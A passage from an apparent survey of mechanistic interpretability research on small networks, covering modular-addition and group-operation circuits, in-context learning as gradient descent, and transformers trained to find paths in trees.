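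On a clock with an odd number of hours, no two hours are exactly opposite, so several circles together can handle the pairs of inputs that one circle handles poorly. The 59-hour network mainly used frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For the inputs 0 and 26, the factor is only 0.03 at frequency 17, but it is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the network failed at particular distances between the inputs, as the formula predicts. With three circles, accuracy reached 91.4%. A network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy didn't depend on the distance between the inputs.

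Two measurements separated these networks. The first compares how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input's vector. The sensitivities should match in a Pizza network, which adds the vectors, and generally differ in a Clock network. Their similarity was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one. The second measures how much the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher values mean less dependence. It was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

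Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs. Networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

The networks had the same training data and perfect accuracy, but a modest change in design was enough to produce a different algorithm. This looked like a counterexample to universality, although weak universality allows for a family of algorithms, and the Clock and Pizza algorithms share their first and last steps. Still, anyone who had reverse-engineered the Clock and assumed it was universal would have wrongly predicted where a Pizza network is fragile.

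In the same study, Zhong and colleagues compared Clock and Pizza in a minority of the networks they trained. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that passed a strict test for being circular. The rest are harder to fit into a family, and Zhong and colleagues left them for future work. Some of these had embeddings that formed a line or a three-dimensional curve.

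### From clocks to groups

Adding hours on a clock forms a group, which is a set of operations where doing one after another always gives an operation in the set, and every operation can be undone. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group, *S*₅, in which order matters. For example, swapping the first two objects and then reversing the order of the last four gives a different result from doing the reversal first.

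Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the Clock is a special case of an algorithm that works for any finite group. The algorithm uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(*a*) to each element *a* so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination. An irreducible representation is one that can't be split into smaller ones. For modular addition, these are essentially sets of 2 × 2 rotation matrices, with one set for each frequency.

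The proposed network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) and multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*). It then scores each answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ is the operation that undoes *c*. If *c* is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For a clock, the trace is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), or twice the Clock score.

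They tested this on seven groups: two groups of integers under modular addition, the symmetry groups of two regular polygons, the permutations of five objects (*S*₅) and of six (*S*₆), and a subgroup of *S*₅. They trained MLPs and transformers on each group, with four random seeds per architecture. In the *S*₅ network they studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Across all the groups and both architectures, the representations a network learned explained nearly all the variance in its embeddings.

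The evidence for universality was mixed. Every network seemed to use the same general algorithm, which supports the weak form of universality. But which representations the networks learned, how many, and in what order varied between seeds, even with identical data and architecture. Of 50 networks trained on *S*₅, most learned two representations and some learned more. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs, although they had more parameters. Simplicity didn't fully explain which representations were learned, since networks learned one four-dimensional representation of *S*₅ much more often than another of the same size.

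### Matrices or cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) challenged the claim that all these networks used one algorithm. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, they repeated the experiment on *S*₅ and *S*₆ with the same architecture and found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number.

In their account, the networks sort rearrangements into sets called cosets. In the simplest example, the two sets are the even and odd rearrangements, which take an even or odd number of swaps. If a neuron receives +1 when the first rearrangement is even and −1 when it is odd, and the reverse for the second, its total input is zero whenever the combined rearrangement is even. Other neurons detect sets such as "all rearrangements that move the first object to fifth place". *S*₅ has 25 sets of this kind, and knowing which of them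 contain a rearrangement is enough to identify it.

Stander and colleagues found that over 99% of the neurons in 228 networks showed some concentration on cosets, usually very strong. Swapping the embeddings for the first and second inputs reduced accuracy to about 1%. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both signs left it unchanged.

In their most distinctive test, they replaced the ReLU with an absolute value. If a neuron detects whether its input is zero, this should help, because a ReLU also outputs zero for negative inputs. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the average error fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They also showed why the earlier evidence was misleading. Counting the cosets that two elements share gives scores that correlate with the traces, even if the network never multiplies a matrix.

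Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained how the neurons work together. In the networks Wu, Jaburi and colleagues could explain, a representation shuffles a small set of vectors. For rearrangements of four objects, these can be the corners of a tetrahedron, which trade places when the objects do. A neuron that measures where one corner ends up uses a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It also gives the same value for every rearrangement that sends the corner to the same place, and those rearrangements form a coset.

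This account also explains why one of the two four-dimensional representations is more common than the other. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the rare one. The circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the common representation takes 25 neurons and the rare one takes 100.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each into a proof of the network's accuracy. Checking every input gives the exact accuracy but is the slowest method. A correct explanation should allow a faster proof that still guarantees high accuracy, for instance by showing that many inputs behave identically. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on *S*₅. The proof based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, and took about a third as long as checking every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks,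 many of which differed from the proposed circuit. The proof based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network.

A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may have discarded useful information. The failures are still informative, because all 100 networks showed both patterns that the earlier teams had reported, and those patterns alone would have suggested that every network worked the same way. Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm, and found effects in the same direction as in the original experiments. Passing those tests therefore doesn't show that a network uses the coset algorithm.

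### One algorithm behind the variants

In 2025, two papers by overlapping teams argued that the differences in modular addition were superficial. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) based its account on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only one number below 91 is in both cosets.

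They first expected networks to use this method exactly. On a 66-hour clock, a neuron with frequency 11 repeats every six hours, so it responds to the remainder after division by six. But networks also learned many frequencies that don't divide the clock evenly, and the neurons for those frequencies looked much the same. On a 67-hour clock, numbers six hours apart are next to each other on the frequency-11 circle, rather than at the same point. McCracken and colleagues call a run of such neighbours an approximate coset. In their abstract algorithm, each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and combining several frequencies identifies the answer.

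According to this account, the number of random frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin between the correct answer and the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, its formula gives four random frequencies at least a 50% chance of scoring the correct answer above every other answer by more than a tenth of the correct answer's score. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five.

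The team tested this on MLPs and on transformers with one to four layers, using clocks of many sizes. The number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with clock size. In MLPs, across a wide range of training settings, the team could replace every neuron with a fitted combination of sine waves and keep perfect accuracy. In later layers of transformers, the fit also needed terms that depend on *a* + *b*, like those in the Clock. On the 66-hour clock, networks tended to learn frequencies that gave exact cosets.

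McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. For permutation groups, they cite Stander and colleagues as support, and they did not examine the groups between modular addition and permutation groups. Wu and colleagues' results weaken that support, because cosets describe the neurons in *S*₅ networks but leave out much of how those neurons combine.

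### Discs and doughnuts

The other paper replied to the Clock and Pizza results directly. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, grouped together all the first-layer neurons that share a frequency and studied the shape that their inputs trace out as *a* and *b* vary. They modelled the input to each neuron as:

cos(*wa* + φ₁) + cos(*wb* + φ₂)

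The phases φ₁ and φ₂ determine which values of *a* and *b* the neuron responds to most strongly. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the group depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, and the shape is a disc, as in the Pizza. If the phases are independent, the group encodes both angles separately, and the shape is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Under these assumptions, the first layer can't contain the Clock's circle of summed angles.

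They compared what four network designs learn, training 703 networks of each, according to the appendix. Two were transformers, one with fixed attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two were MLPs, one that added the two embeddings and one that received them side by side. For each neuron, they recorded the pair of inputs that activated it most. They compared the designs using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero when the two are identical.

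The two kinds of transformer were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, depending on the details of the measurement, while the two kinds of MLP were 0.26 to 0.29 apart. The team also examined a group of neurons from each of two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one Clock and one Pizza. In each group, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the shape was a disc.

Another test counted the holes in the shapes. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed space. Across 100 networks of each type, both kinds of transformer mostly had discs in the first layer, while the MLP with side-by-side inputs had a torus. In deeper layers the shapes became closer to a circle, which matches the circular arrangement of the answers.

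Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude from this that fixed and ordinary attention lead to the same algorithm, but their results support a weaker claim. The differences between the two transformers were small but statistically significant. On the older measure of sensitivity to each input, however, the distance between them was 0.77, which the paper's appendix labels a very strong difference. The distributions overlap, so neither of the older measures can classify every network, but attention clearly affects how these networks compute. The appendix describes ordinary attention as a weak nonlinearity that gives a few neurons the Clock's terms. The evidence therefore undermines the sharp division between Clock and Pizza, but it doesn't show that the networks are identical.

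### What a shared algorithm would rule out

Any two networks look alike if described abstractly enough. All networks that add perfectly compute the same function, but hardly any have the same weights. A claim that they share an algorithm has to be more specific than the function and less specific than the weights, and it is only useful if some possible network would prove it wrong.

Part of the 2025 accounts fails this test. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron that follows a sine wave satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. A ReLU keeps the part of the wave above zero, which is always an unbroken arc of the neuron's circle, and they define an approximate coset as an unbroken arc. Even a set that contains every number on the clock meets the definition. Once researchers know that the neurons follow sine waves, they learn nothing new by finding that the neurons activate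 on approximate cosets.

The geometric account has a similar weakness. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that universality may mean that networks learn one universal shape or linear projections of it. But if a network places both numbers on circles and its first layer only takes weighted sums, the result has to be a linear projection of a torus, which could be a disc, a circle, a line or a single point. The finding that ordinary attention mostly did not multiply the inputs before they reached the first layer is informative, because it could have done so.

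Experiments could have disproved other claims by finding that neurons mix many frequencies, or that the number of frequencies grows in proportion to the size of the clock. The number does grow this way in MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learn about half as many frequencies as the clock has hours. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding sharply reduces the number, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. The logarithmic rule therefore doesn't hold for every architecture. A good further test would be to check whether neurons follow sine waves in the networks with non-circular embeddings that Zhong and colleagues set aside. If they don't, the shared algorithm is not universal even for this task.

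The right level of abstraction also depends on what researchers want to predict. They can use the shared algorithm to predict roughly how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus, but they need the Pizza formula to predict that a network reduced to its frequency-17 circle will struggle to add 0 and 26. The two camps also measured different things. Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza by the pattern in its output scores, not by the circuit that produces them, while the 2025 reply mainly compares shapes in the first layer. Two networks could start from the same disc and still produce outputs that depend to different degrees on the distance between the inputs. For modular addition, weak universality holds up well as a claim about a family of algorithms, but differences within the family matter for predicting errors.

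A more demanding approach is to derive what a network will learn before looking inside it. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) does this for networks that combine a sequence of group elements, and shows that they learn frequencies, or their equivalents in other groups, in order of importance to the task. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) addresses the same question for pairs of elements in any finite group. These results help explain why irreducible representations keep appearing, but do not yet settle which ones a particular network will learn. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the selection still varies between random seeds, and researchers only discover it after training.

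## Experiments on in-context learning as gradient descent

A language model can often learn a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if the prompt contains several film reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by an unlabelled one, the model will usually label the last one correctly. In late 2022, several groups proposed that transformers learn in context by running gradient descent inside their layers, with the examples in the prompt as training data. This is the most direct claim that a trained network contains an optimisation algorithm that nobody programmed into it.

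The proposal combines three claims. The first is that some setting of a transformer's weights would make it perform gradient descent. The second is that small transformers learn such weights when trained on suitable tasks. The third and strongest is that large language models learn from ordinary prompts in this way. A proof that such weights exist doesn't show that training finds them, and even if small transformers learn them, large language models may not.

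### One layer of attention as one step of gradient descent

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that suitable weights exist for linear regression. In the simplest case, the prompt contains pairs of numbers (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) and a new input *x*, and the task is to predict the matching *y*. The model to fit is a line through the origin, *y* = *wx*, and the usual objective is half the sum of the squared errors:

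*L*(*w*) = ½ Σ (*wxᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the slope by:

Δ*w* = η Σ (*yᵢ* − *wxᵢ*) *xᵢ*

The prediction for the new input therefore changes by:

Δ*w* · *x* = η Σ (*yᵢ* − *wxᵢ*) (*xᵢx*)

This sum has the same form as attention. An attention head scores other positions by comparing a "query" from the current position with their "keys", and copies information from them as "values". Here the query is *x*, the keys are the inputs *xᵢ*, and each value is the current error on the corresponding example times the step size. The match is exact for linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the operation that makes the attention weights add up to one. The proof gives weight matrices that produce these keys, queries and values. It averages the loss over the examples instead of summing it, which only rescales the step size.

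For example, suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), the new input is 3, the starting slope is 0 and the step size is 0.1. The errors are 2 and 3, so gradient descent changes the slope by 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 3 × 2) = 0.8 and predicts 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The attention head multiplies the query by each key, which gives 3 and 6. It weights the values 0.2 and 0.3 by these products and gets 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4.

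A second layer can take a second step because the first layer also updates the examples. It subtracts from each *y* the part that the new slope explains, so 2 becomes 1.2 and 3 becomes 1.4. The second layer then adds 0.1 × (1.2 × 3 + 1.4 × 6) = 1.2, which brings the prediction to 3.6. Further layers raise it to 4.2 and then 4.5. Each step halves the remaining distance to 4.8, the prediction of the best-fitting line (slope 1.6). Because the network changes the data, it doesn't need to store the slope, and a researcher who searched the activations for one might not find it.

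### What small networks learn

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems, each with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs, and compared it with the layer from the proof. The two layers made almost identical predictions and responded to changes in the query in almost the same way. They also failed in the same way on inputs larger than those in training, for which the learned step size was too big. The most direct evidence was that the trained weights visibly matched the constructed ones after a correction for scale, and that a layer with the average of the two sets of weights performed just as well.

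Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Plain gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because a step size that is safe for the steep directions of the loss is too small for the shallow ones. The trained networks behaved like a variant called GD++, which partly corrects this by transforming the inputs at every step. Matching a five-layer network required tuning a step size and a correction strength for each layer, ten numbers in all. The behaviour then matched almost perfectly, but averaging the trained and constructed weights increased the error. The evidence that deeper networks run GD++ is therefore weaker than the evidence that a single layer runs gradient descent.

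Those networks were trained directly on regression problems, so training rewarded only learning from examples. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) used a setting closer to language modelling, in which the network only had to predict the next item in a sequence. Each item was a list of numbers describing the state of a simulated system. In the simplest version, each state was the previous state multiplied by a matrix, plus some noise. The matrix stayed the same within a sequence but was chosen at random for each new one, so the network could not memorise it and had to estimate it from the states it had seen so far.

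To fit a regression, these networks would first need a training set of pairs, with one state as the input and the next state as the label. The first layer seemed to build these pairs. Linear probes could read the previous state almost perfectly from the first layer's output at the current position. When each observation revealed only part of the state, the probes could read several earlier observations, which a regression would need in that case.

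The team then studied networks made only of linear attention, with the pairs already joined. A single layer learned one step of gradient descent almost exactly, including a good starting point for the step. In a six-layer network, the team could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with 16 numbers and lose almost no performance. Training had therefore found a very regular solution, but the team couldn't tell from these numbers which algorithm it was, so they used two kinds of probe. One tried to predict the next state from each layer's activations, and it became more accurate with depth, as expected if the layers gradually improve a prediction. The other tested for a sign of preconditioning, a way of rescaling a problem so that gradient descent solves it faster.

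In the example with two pairs, preconditioning means dividing the query by the curvature of the loss. The curvature is the sum of the squared inputs, 1 + 4 = 5, so the query becomes 0.6. A single gradient step of size 1 then predicts 2 × 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 2 × 0.6 = 4.8, the least-squares answer. When the inputs are vectors, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of a matrix. Attention layers can approximate this inverse by repeated correction, and a final layer then takes the gradient step. The probe for the rescaled query also became more accurate with depth, both in the linear networks and in standard transformers with softmax attention and MLPs.

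The internal evidence matters because the two methods can make identical predictions. Suppose each layer corrects its estimate *z* of the rescaled query by adding 0.1 × (3 − 5*z*). Starting from 0, the estimates are 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525. The final step multiplies them by 8, the sum of each *x* times its *y*, giving predictions of 2.4, 3.6 and 4.2, the same as in plain gradient descent. From these outputs alone, an observer couldn't tell whether the network was repeatedly correcting the slope or the query. Since both probes succeeded, von Oswald and colleagues conclude that the trained networks use both methods to some extent, but the probes don't show how much the networks rely on each.

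Two other results support the regression account for standard transformers. As sequences got longer, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer networks fell in almost the same way as those of three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm, whose settings the team had tuned for accuracy, not for resemblance to the networks. The team also found that, with enough input dimensions, replacing any single softmax layer after the first with a linear one made little difference. That counts against a circuit like the induction circuit, which relies on the softmax to find the most similar earlier input and then copies what followed it. In the example with two pairs, such a circuit would answer about 3 for the input 3, because the nearest earlier input is 2, which has the label 3.

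### Higher-order methods and the limits of training

Higher-order methods use the curvature of a loss as well as its gradient. The best known is Newton's method, which in the example divides the gradient's pull of 8 by the curvature of 5 and reaches the best slope, 1.6, in one step. GD++ and the preconditioning stage both use some curvature information. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, by Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), describes an earlier study in which only small models resembled gradient descent, while larger ones behaved more like exact least squares. Evidence from several sources therefore suggests that networks with enough layers use something faster than plain gradient descent.

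The best algorithm can also depend on the number of examples in the prompt. In his thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) analysed a two-layer linear transformer that uses the same weights in both layers, on regression problems with two-dimensional inputs. The best weights only rescale the gradient when the prompt has fewer than 15 examples, but also rotate it when there are 15 or more. Two networks with the same design could therefore both learn preconditioned gradient descent but change the gradient differently, because one trained on longer prompts.

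Training may not find a good algorithm even when one exists. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) raises this problem, because the training loss has a complicated shape and gradient descent could get stuck. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved a result about what training finds in a simple case, where one layer of linear attention predicts the next item in a sequence. Each item is the previous one multiplied by a diagonal matrix whose entries have absolute value one. The proof assumes that the starting weights already have a certain diagonal pattern and that training takes infinitely small steps.

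Under these assumptions, whether the layer learns gradient descent depends on the first item of each sequence. If that item's coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, for example, the layer always learns to perform one step of gradient descent on least squares. If the first item is always a vector of ones, it generally does not. In simulations of that case, the trained layer seemed to use a preconditioned version of gradient descent.

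Zheng and colleagues also showed that a network can learn gradient descent and still predict badly. With normally distributed first items, the layer's predictions average about a fifth of the correct value, even with unlimited context. The layer has to use one step size for all sequences, and training sets it to minimise squared error. This gives most weight to sequences with large values, which need small steps, so the step is much too small for a typical sequence. The layer succeeds under a stricter condition, which holds, for instance, if the first item has a single non-zero coordinate of fixed size. The 2023 experiments suggest that more layers may remove this limit, but the proof doesn't cover networks with more layers.

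### The claim about language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the idea to pretrained language models. They observed that, without the softmax, attention to the examples in a prompt has the same effect as adding an update to a weight matrix. This update is a sum with one term for each token in the examples, much as a gradient descent update is a sum with one term for each training example. They therefore described in-context learning as "implicit finetuning", meaning that the prompt has the same kind of effect as further training on the examples.

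This derivation leaves out an important part of the 2022 construction, in which the values that attention copies are errors, the differences between the labels and the current predictions. In a language model, the values are whatever its weights produce from each token. Dai and colleagues call them "meta-gradients" by analogy, but their derivation doesn't identify a loss that they are the gradients of. The case that a language model reduces some error on the examples therefore rests on experiments.

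They tested models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on six text classification datasets. They compared prompts of up to 32 examples with one pass of fine-tuning on the same examples in the same order. The fine-tuning changed only the matrices that produce keys and values. It corrected some of the errors that the models made without examples. In-context learning corrected 86% of those same errors in the smaller model and 89% in the larger. They then compared how the two methods changed the output of each attention layer, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, compared with about zero for random changes.

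The overlap in correct answers is weak evidence, because any two accurate methods will get most of the same items right. In-context learning was also much better than the fine-tuning it supposedly imitates. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the examples in its prompt.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*. They found that the original team's method can create similarity by itself, because it rescales the attention outputs to the same length before comparing them. Two unrelated random changes, if large enough, can score 0.25 after this rescaling. The average score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 when they left the rescaling out.

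They also ran the test on models with random weights, which can't learn in context. On five datasets, these models scored between 0.04 and 0.18, about the same as the trained model, so similarity at this level can't be evidence of a learned optimiser. On a measure based on changes in attention patterns, the trained model scored clearly higher on one dataset (0.31 compared with 0.05), moderately higher on two, and close to the random models on the other two.

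The same team pointed out that in a single pass through a transformer, only earlier layers can affect what a layer does, whereas in fine-tuning, the gradient for a layer also depends on all the layers after it. When the team changed the fine-tuning so that each layer learned only from its own output, the average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention patterns. The modified version describes in-context learning better, but still poorly, since both similarities remain low.

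Shen and colleagues tested whether the order of the examples matters. Ordinary gradient descent adds up the gradients from all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but in-context learning is known to depend on order. The team gave the language model LLaMA-7B eight news examples in ten different orders. Its output varied more than that of models fine-tuned on the same examples, even when the fine-tuning processed the examples in sequence, so that their order could affect the result.

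This is good evidence that in-context learning does not exactly match standard fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence against the idea that language models run some form of gradient descent. A model that reads from left to right processes early examples with less context than late ones, so in a deep transformer even a stack of gradient steps would be sensitive to order.

Shen and colleagues also compared the ten next words each method predicted as most likely. In-context learning shared fewer of these words with fine-tuning than with in-context learning on the same prompt in a different order. They also argued that the 2022 construction needs key and query matrices that are over 99.99% zeros, whereas LLaMA's contain far fewer values near zero. This argument is less convincing because the construction depends only on the products of certain matrices, so a network could run the same algorithm in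 rotated coordinates, where hardly any entries would be zero.

The experiments leave one version of the claim largely untested. A language model might contain a small internal model, like the line in the regression example, and fit it to the prompt while the rest of the network stays fixed. Shen and colleagues looked for this by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, and found no match with in-context learning. But they could not search every subset of weights, and the internal model need not correspond to any of them, since the 2022 construction doesn't store the slope in the network's weights. There is little evidence that language models work this way, but these tests could easily have missed it.

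### Writing a prompt as a weight update

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that a prompt has exactly the same effect on a transformer block as a change to the weights of its MLP, which seems at first to revive the idea of implicit fine-tuning. Unlike the earlier derivation, their proof allows softmax attention and any number of heads.

The idea is easiest to see with single numbers. Suppose the MLP multiplies its input by 2. Without the examples in the prompt, attention passes it a 1, and with them it passes a 1.5, so the MLP produces 3 instead of 2. You could get the same result without the examples by raising the weight from 2 to 3. In a real network, the inputs are vectors and the weights form a matrix *W*. If *a* is the attention output without the examples and δ is the change they cause, the smallest suitable update is:

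Δ*W* = (*W*δ)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

The team confirmed the equivalence in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, where the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. They also showed that if you add the examples one at a time, you can write the resulting updates as gradient descent on a changing loss. But, as they acknowledge, you can write any series of additions this way if you choose the loss to fit them. The theorem also holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones, so it applies even to networks that learn nothing from their prompts.

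The equivalence is therefore not evidence that a network contains an optimiser. Dherin and colleagues say that the network never computes these weight updates, and that they are describing a different calculation with the same output. The updates also differ for each token, so one prompt doesn't correspond to one fine-tuned model. Dherin and colleagues found that, in a transformer trained on regression, the updates pointed in similar directions to those of real fine-tuning. This is more informative, because the equivalence didn't guarantee it, but regression is the kind of task on which earlier work had found gradient descent.

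### Different strategies for different training data

Regression on new problems is only one kind of in-context learning. A network trained repeatedly on the same few problems can do better by identifying which one it has been given than by fitting a slope from scratch. Suppose every training problem had a slope of exactly 1 or 2, with little noise. Given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), the network should treat 2 as the more likely slope and predict about 6 for an input of 3, instead of the 4.8 that least squares gives.

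In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in three settings: linear regression, classification, and predicting which type of ball will come out of an urn next. In each, they trained transformers on a fixed set of tasks and varied the size of the set. They compared the transformers' outputs with those of two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes the current task is one of those in the training set, while the generalising predictor assumes it could be any task of the same kind.

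With few tasks, the networks learned to behave like the memorising predictor, and with many they behaved like the generalising one. With numbers in between, they generalised first and switched to memorising after more training. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Memorising fits the training data better but requires a more complex solution, which networks are slower to adopt. A formula based on this idea, with three adjustable numbers, predicted the networks' outputs throughout training almost perfectly without using their weights. It doesn't explain how the networks compute those outputs.

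Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten possible states, and they varied the number of chains in the training set. To trace the transformers' circuits, they removed one connection at a time and measured how much the predictions changed.

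They found four strategies, depending on whether the network generalised or memorised and whether it used the frequencies of single states or of pairs. Early in training, most networks predicted states in proportion to how often they had appeared in the sequence. Networks trained on many chains then switched abruptly to an induction circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and counts what followed them. Networks trained on few chains instead learned to identify which chain had produced the sequence. In the more advanced version of this strategy, the first layer collects information about pairs of neighbouring states. The second layer's attention pools this information across the sequence into a summary of the chain, which an MLP uses to produce the memorised probabilities.

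Changing only the number of chains was enough to produce a different circuit, just as a single change in the set-up was for the Clock and Pizza algorithms. Gibson and colleagues could use the number of chains and the length of training to predict which circuit would dominate. They also showed, in a simplified model, that the memorising circuit can generalise as well as possible under some conditions. Two different mechanisms could then give the same answers, and behavioural tests like those of Wurgaft and colleagues could not distinguish them.

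The four circuits count states, or use the counts to recall something stored. None of them runs gradient descent on a model of the task. This doesn't conflict with the regression experiments, since counting is already the best general method for Markov chains, but it suggests that in-context learning is a collection of abilities and not a single algorithm. A model could use several of these abilities on an ordinary language prompt. When it sees a few labelled film reviews, it may mostly be recognising a familiar task, as Shen and colleagues suggest, and need to learn very little about how to do it.

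### Whether fitting a regression is optimisation

Von Oswald and colleagues present their 2023 networks as a toy example of the mesa-optimisers that Hubinger and colleagues described. In a network whose layers perform successive gradient steps, the candidates are the slopes 0, 0.8, 1.2 and so on. The layers compute the errors on the examples and use them to improve the slope, so an internal objective guides the corrections. This meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, although the network never calculates the total error or chooses between two slopes.

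It is more doubtful whether a single layer is an optimiser. If it starts from a slope of zero, its prediction in the example is 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 3 × 2) × 3. This formula comes from gradient descent, but the layer evaluates it once and never revises the result, so it seems odd to say that the layer is searching for anything. The best-supported case of learned gradient descent, where the weights themselves match those needed for gradient descent, therefore looks the least like an optimiser.

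None of these networks searches in the narrower sense of generating several candidates and selecting among them. The memorising circuit that Gibson and colleagues traced seems to go from a summary of the sequence to a prediction without scoring the memorised chains one by one, whereas an ideal memorising predictor weighs every chain.

Training also fixes the objective. Von Oswald and colleagues trained networks to predict sequences, then gave them ordinary regression problems, with inputs and labels alternating. The networks improved as they saw more examples, but did worse than they should have, because they treated every item as a label for the one before. In the running example, the sequence is 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, where the last 3 is the new input. It contains the correct pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), but also the false pairs (2, 2) and (3, 3). The best slope for all four is 21/18, or about 1.17,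 which gives a prediction of 3.5 instead of 4.8. The networks fitted their training objective well, but the task needed a different one. Fine-tuning a separator token to go between the pairs considerably reduced the problem.

This is a harmless version of the mismatch that worries safety researchers. The objective concerns how well a line fits some numbers, and the network doesn't choose actions to bring about an outcome, which is why the researchers who studied the Sokoban network don't regard regression as agentic optimisation. The network is also far from doing general-purpose search. If you asked a general-purpose search system to minimise the sum of the absolute errors instead of the squared ones, it would choose a slope of 1.5 and predict 4.5. The regression networks can adapt to new data, but they have no input for specifying a different objective.

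## Small networks trained to find routes: trees, graphs and Sokoban

The regression networks fit a line to data, but they don't choose actions. Route-finding is closer to the kind of optimisation that worries safety researchers, because the network has to choose a step now for a benefit that only comes several steps later. Methods for finding routes are also well understood, so researchers can compare what they find inside a network with a textbook search algorithm.

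### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes, each with at most two children. The prompt lists the connections in random order, then the goal, which is at the tip of a branch, and then the root. The model must output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. It has six layers, one attention head per layer, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it output the complete correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

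Going down from the root means choosing between branches, but going up from the goal doesn't, because every node has only one parent. Suppose node 1 is the root and has children 2 and 3, node 3 has children 4 and 5, and node 5 has children 6 and 7. If the goal is 6, the model has to choose 3 as its first step. It can find that step by looking up the parent of 6, which is 5, then the parent of 5, which is 3, then the parent of 3, which is the root.

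The trained model does this one step per layer. The head in the first layer copies each parent into its child's position and the goal into the last position of the prompt. In each later layer, a head finds the node reached so far and copies that node's parent into the last position. Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads. With six layers, the model can climb at most five connections.

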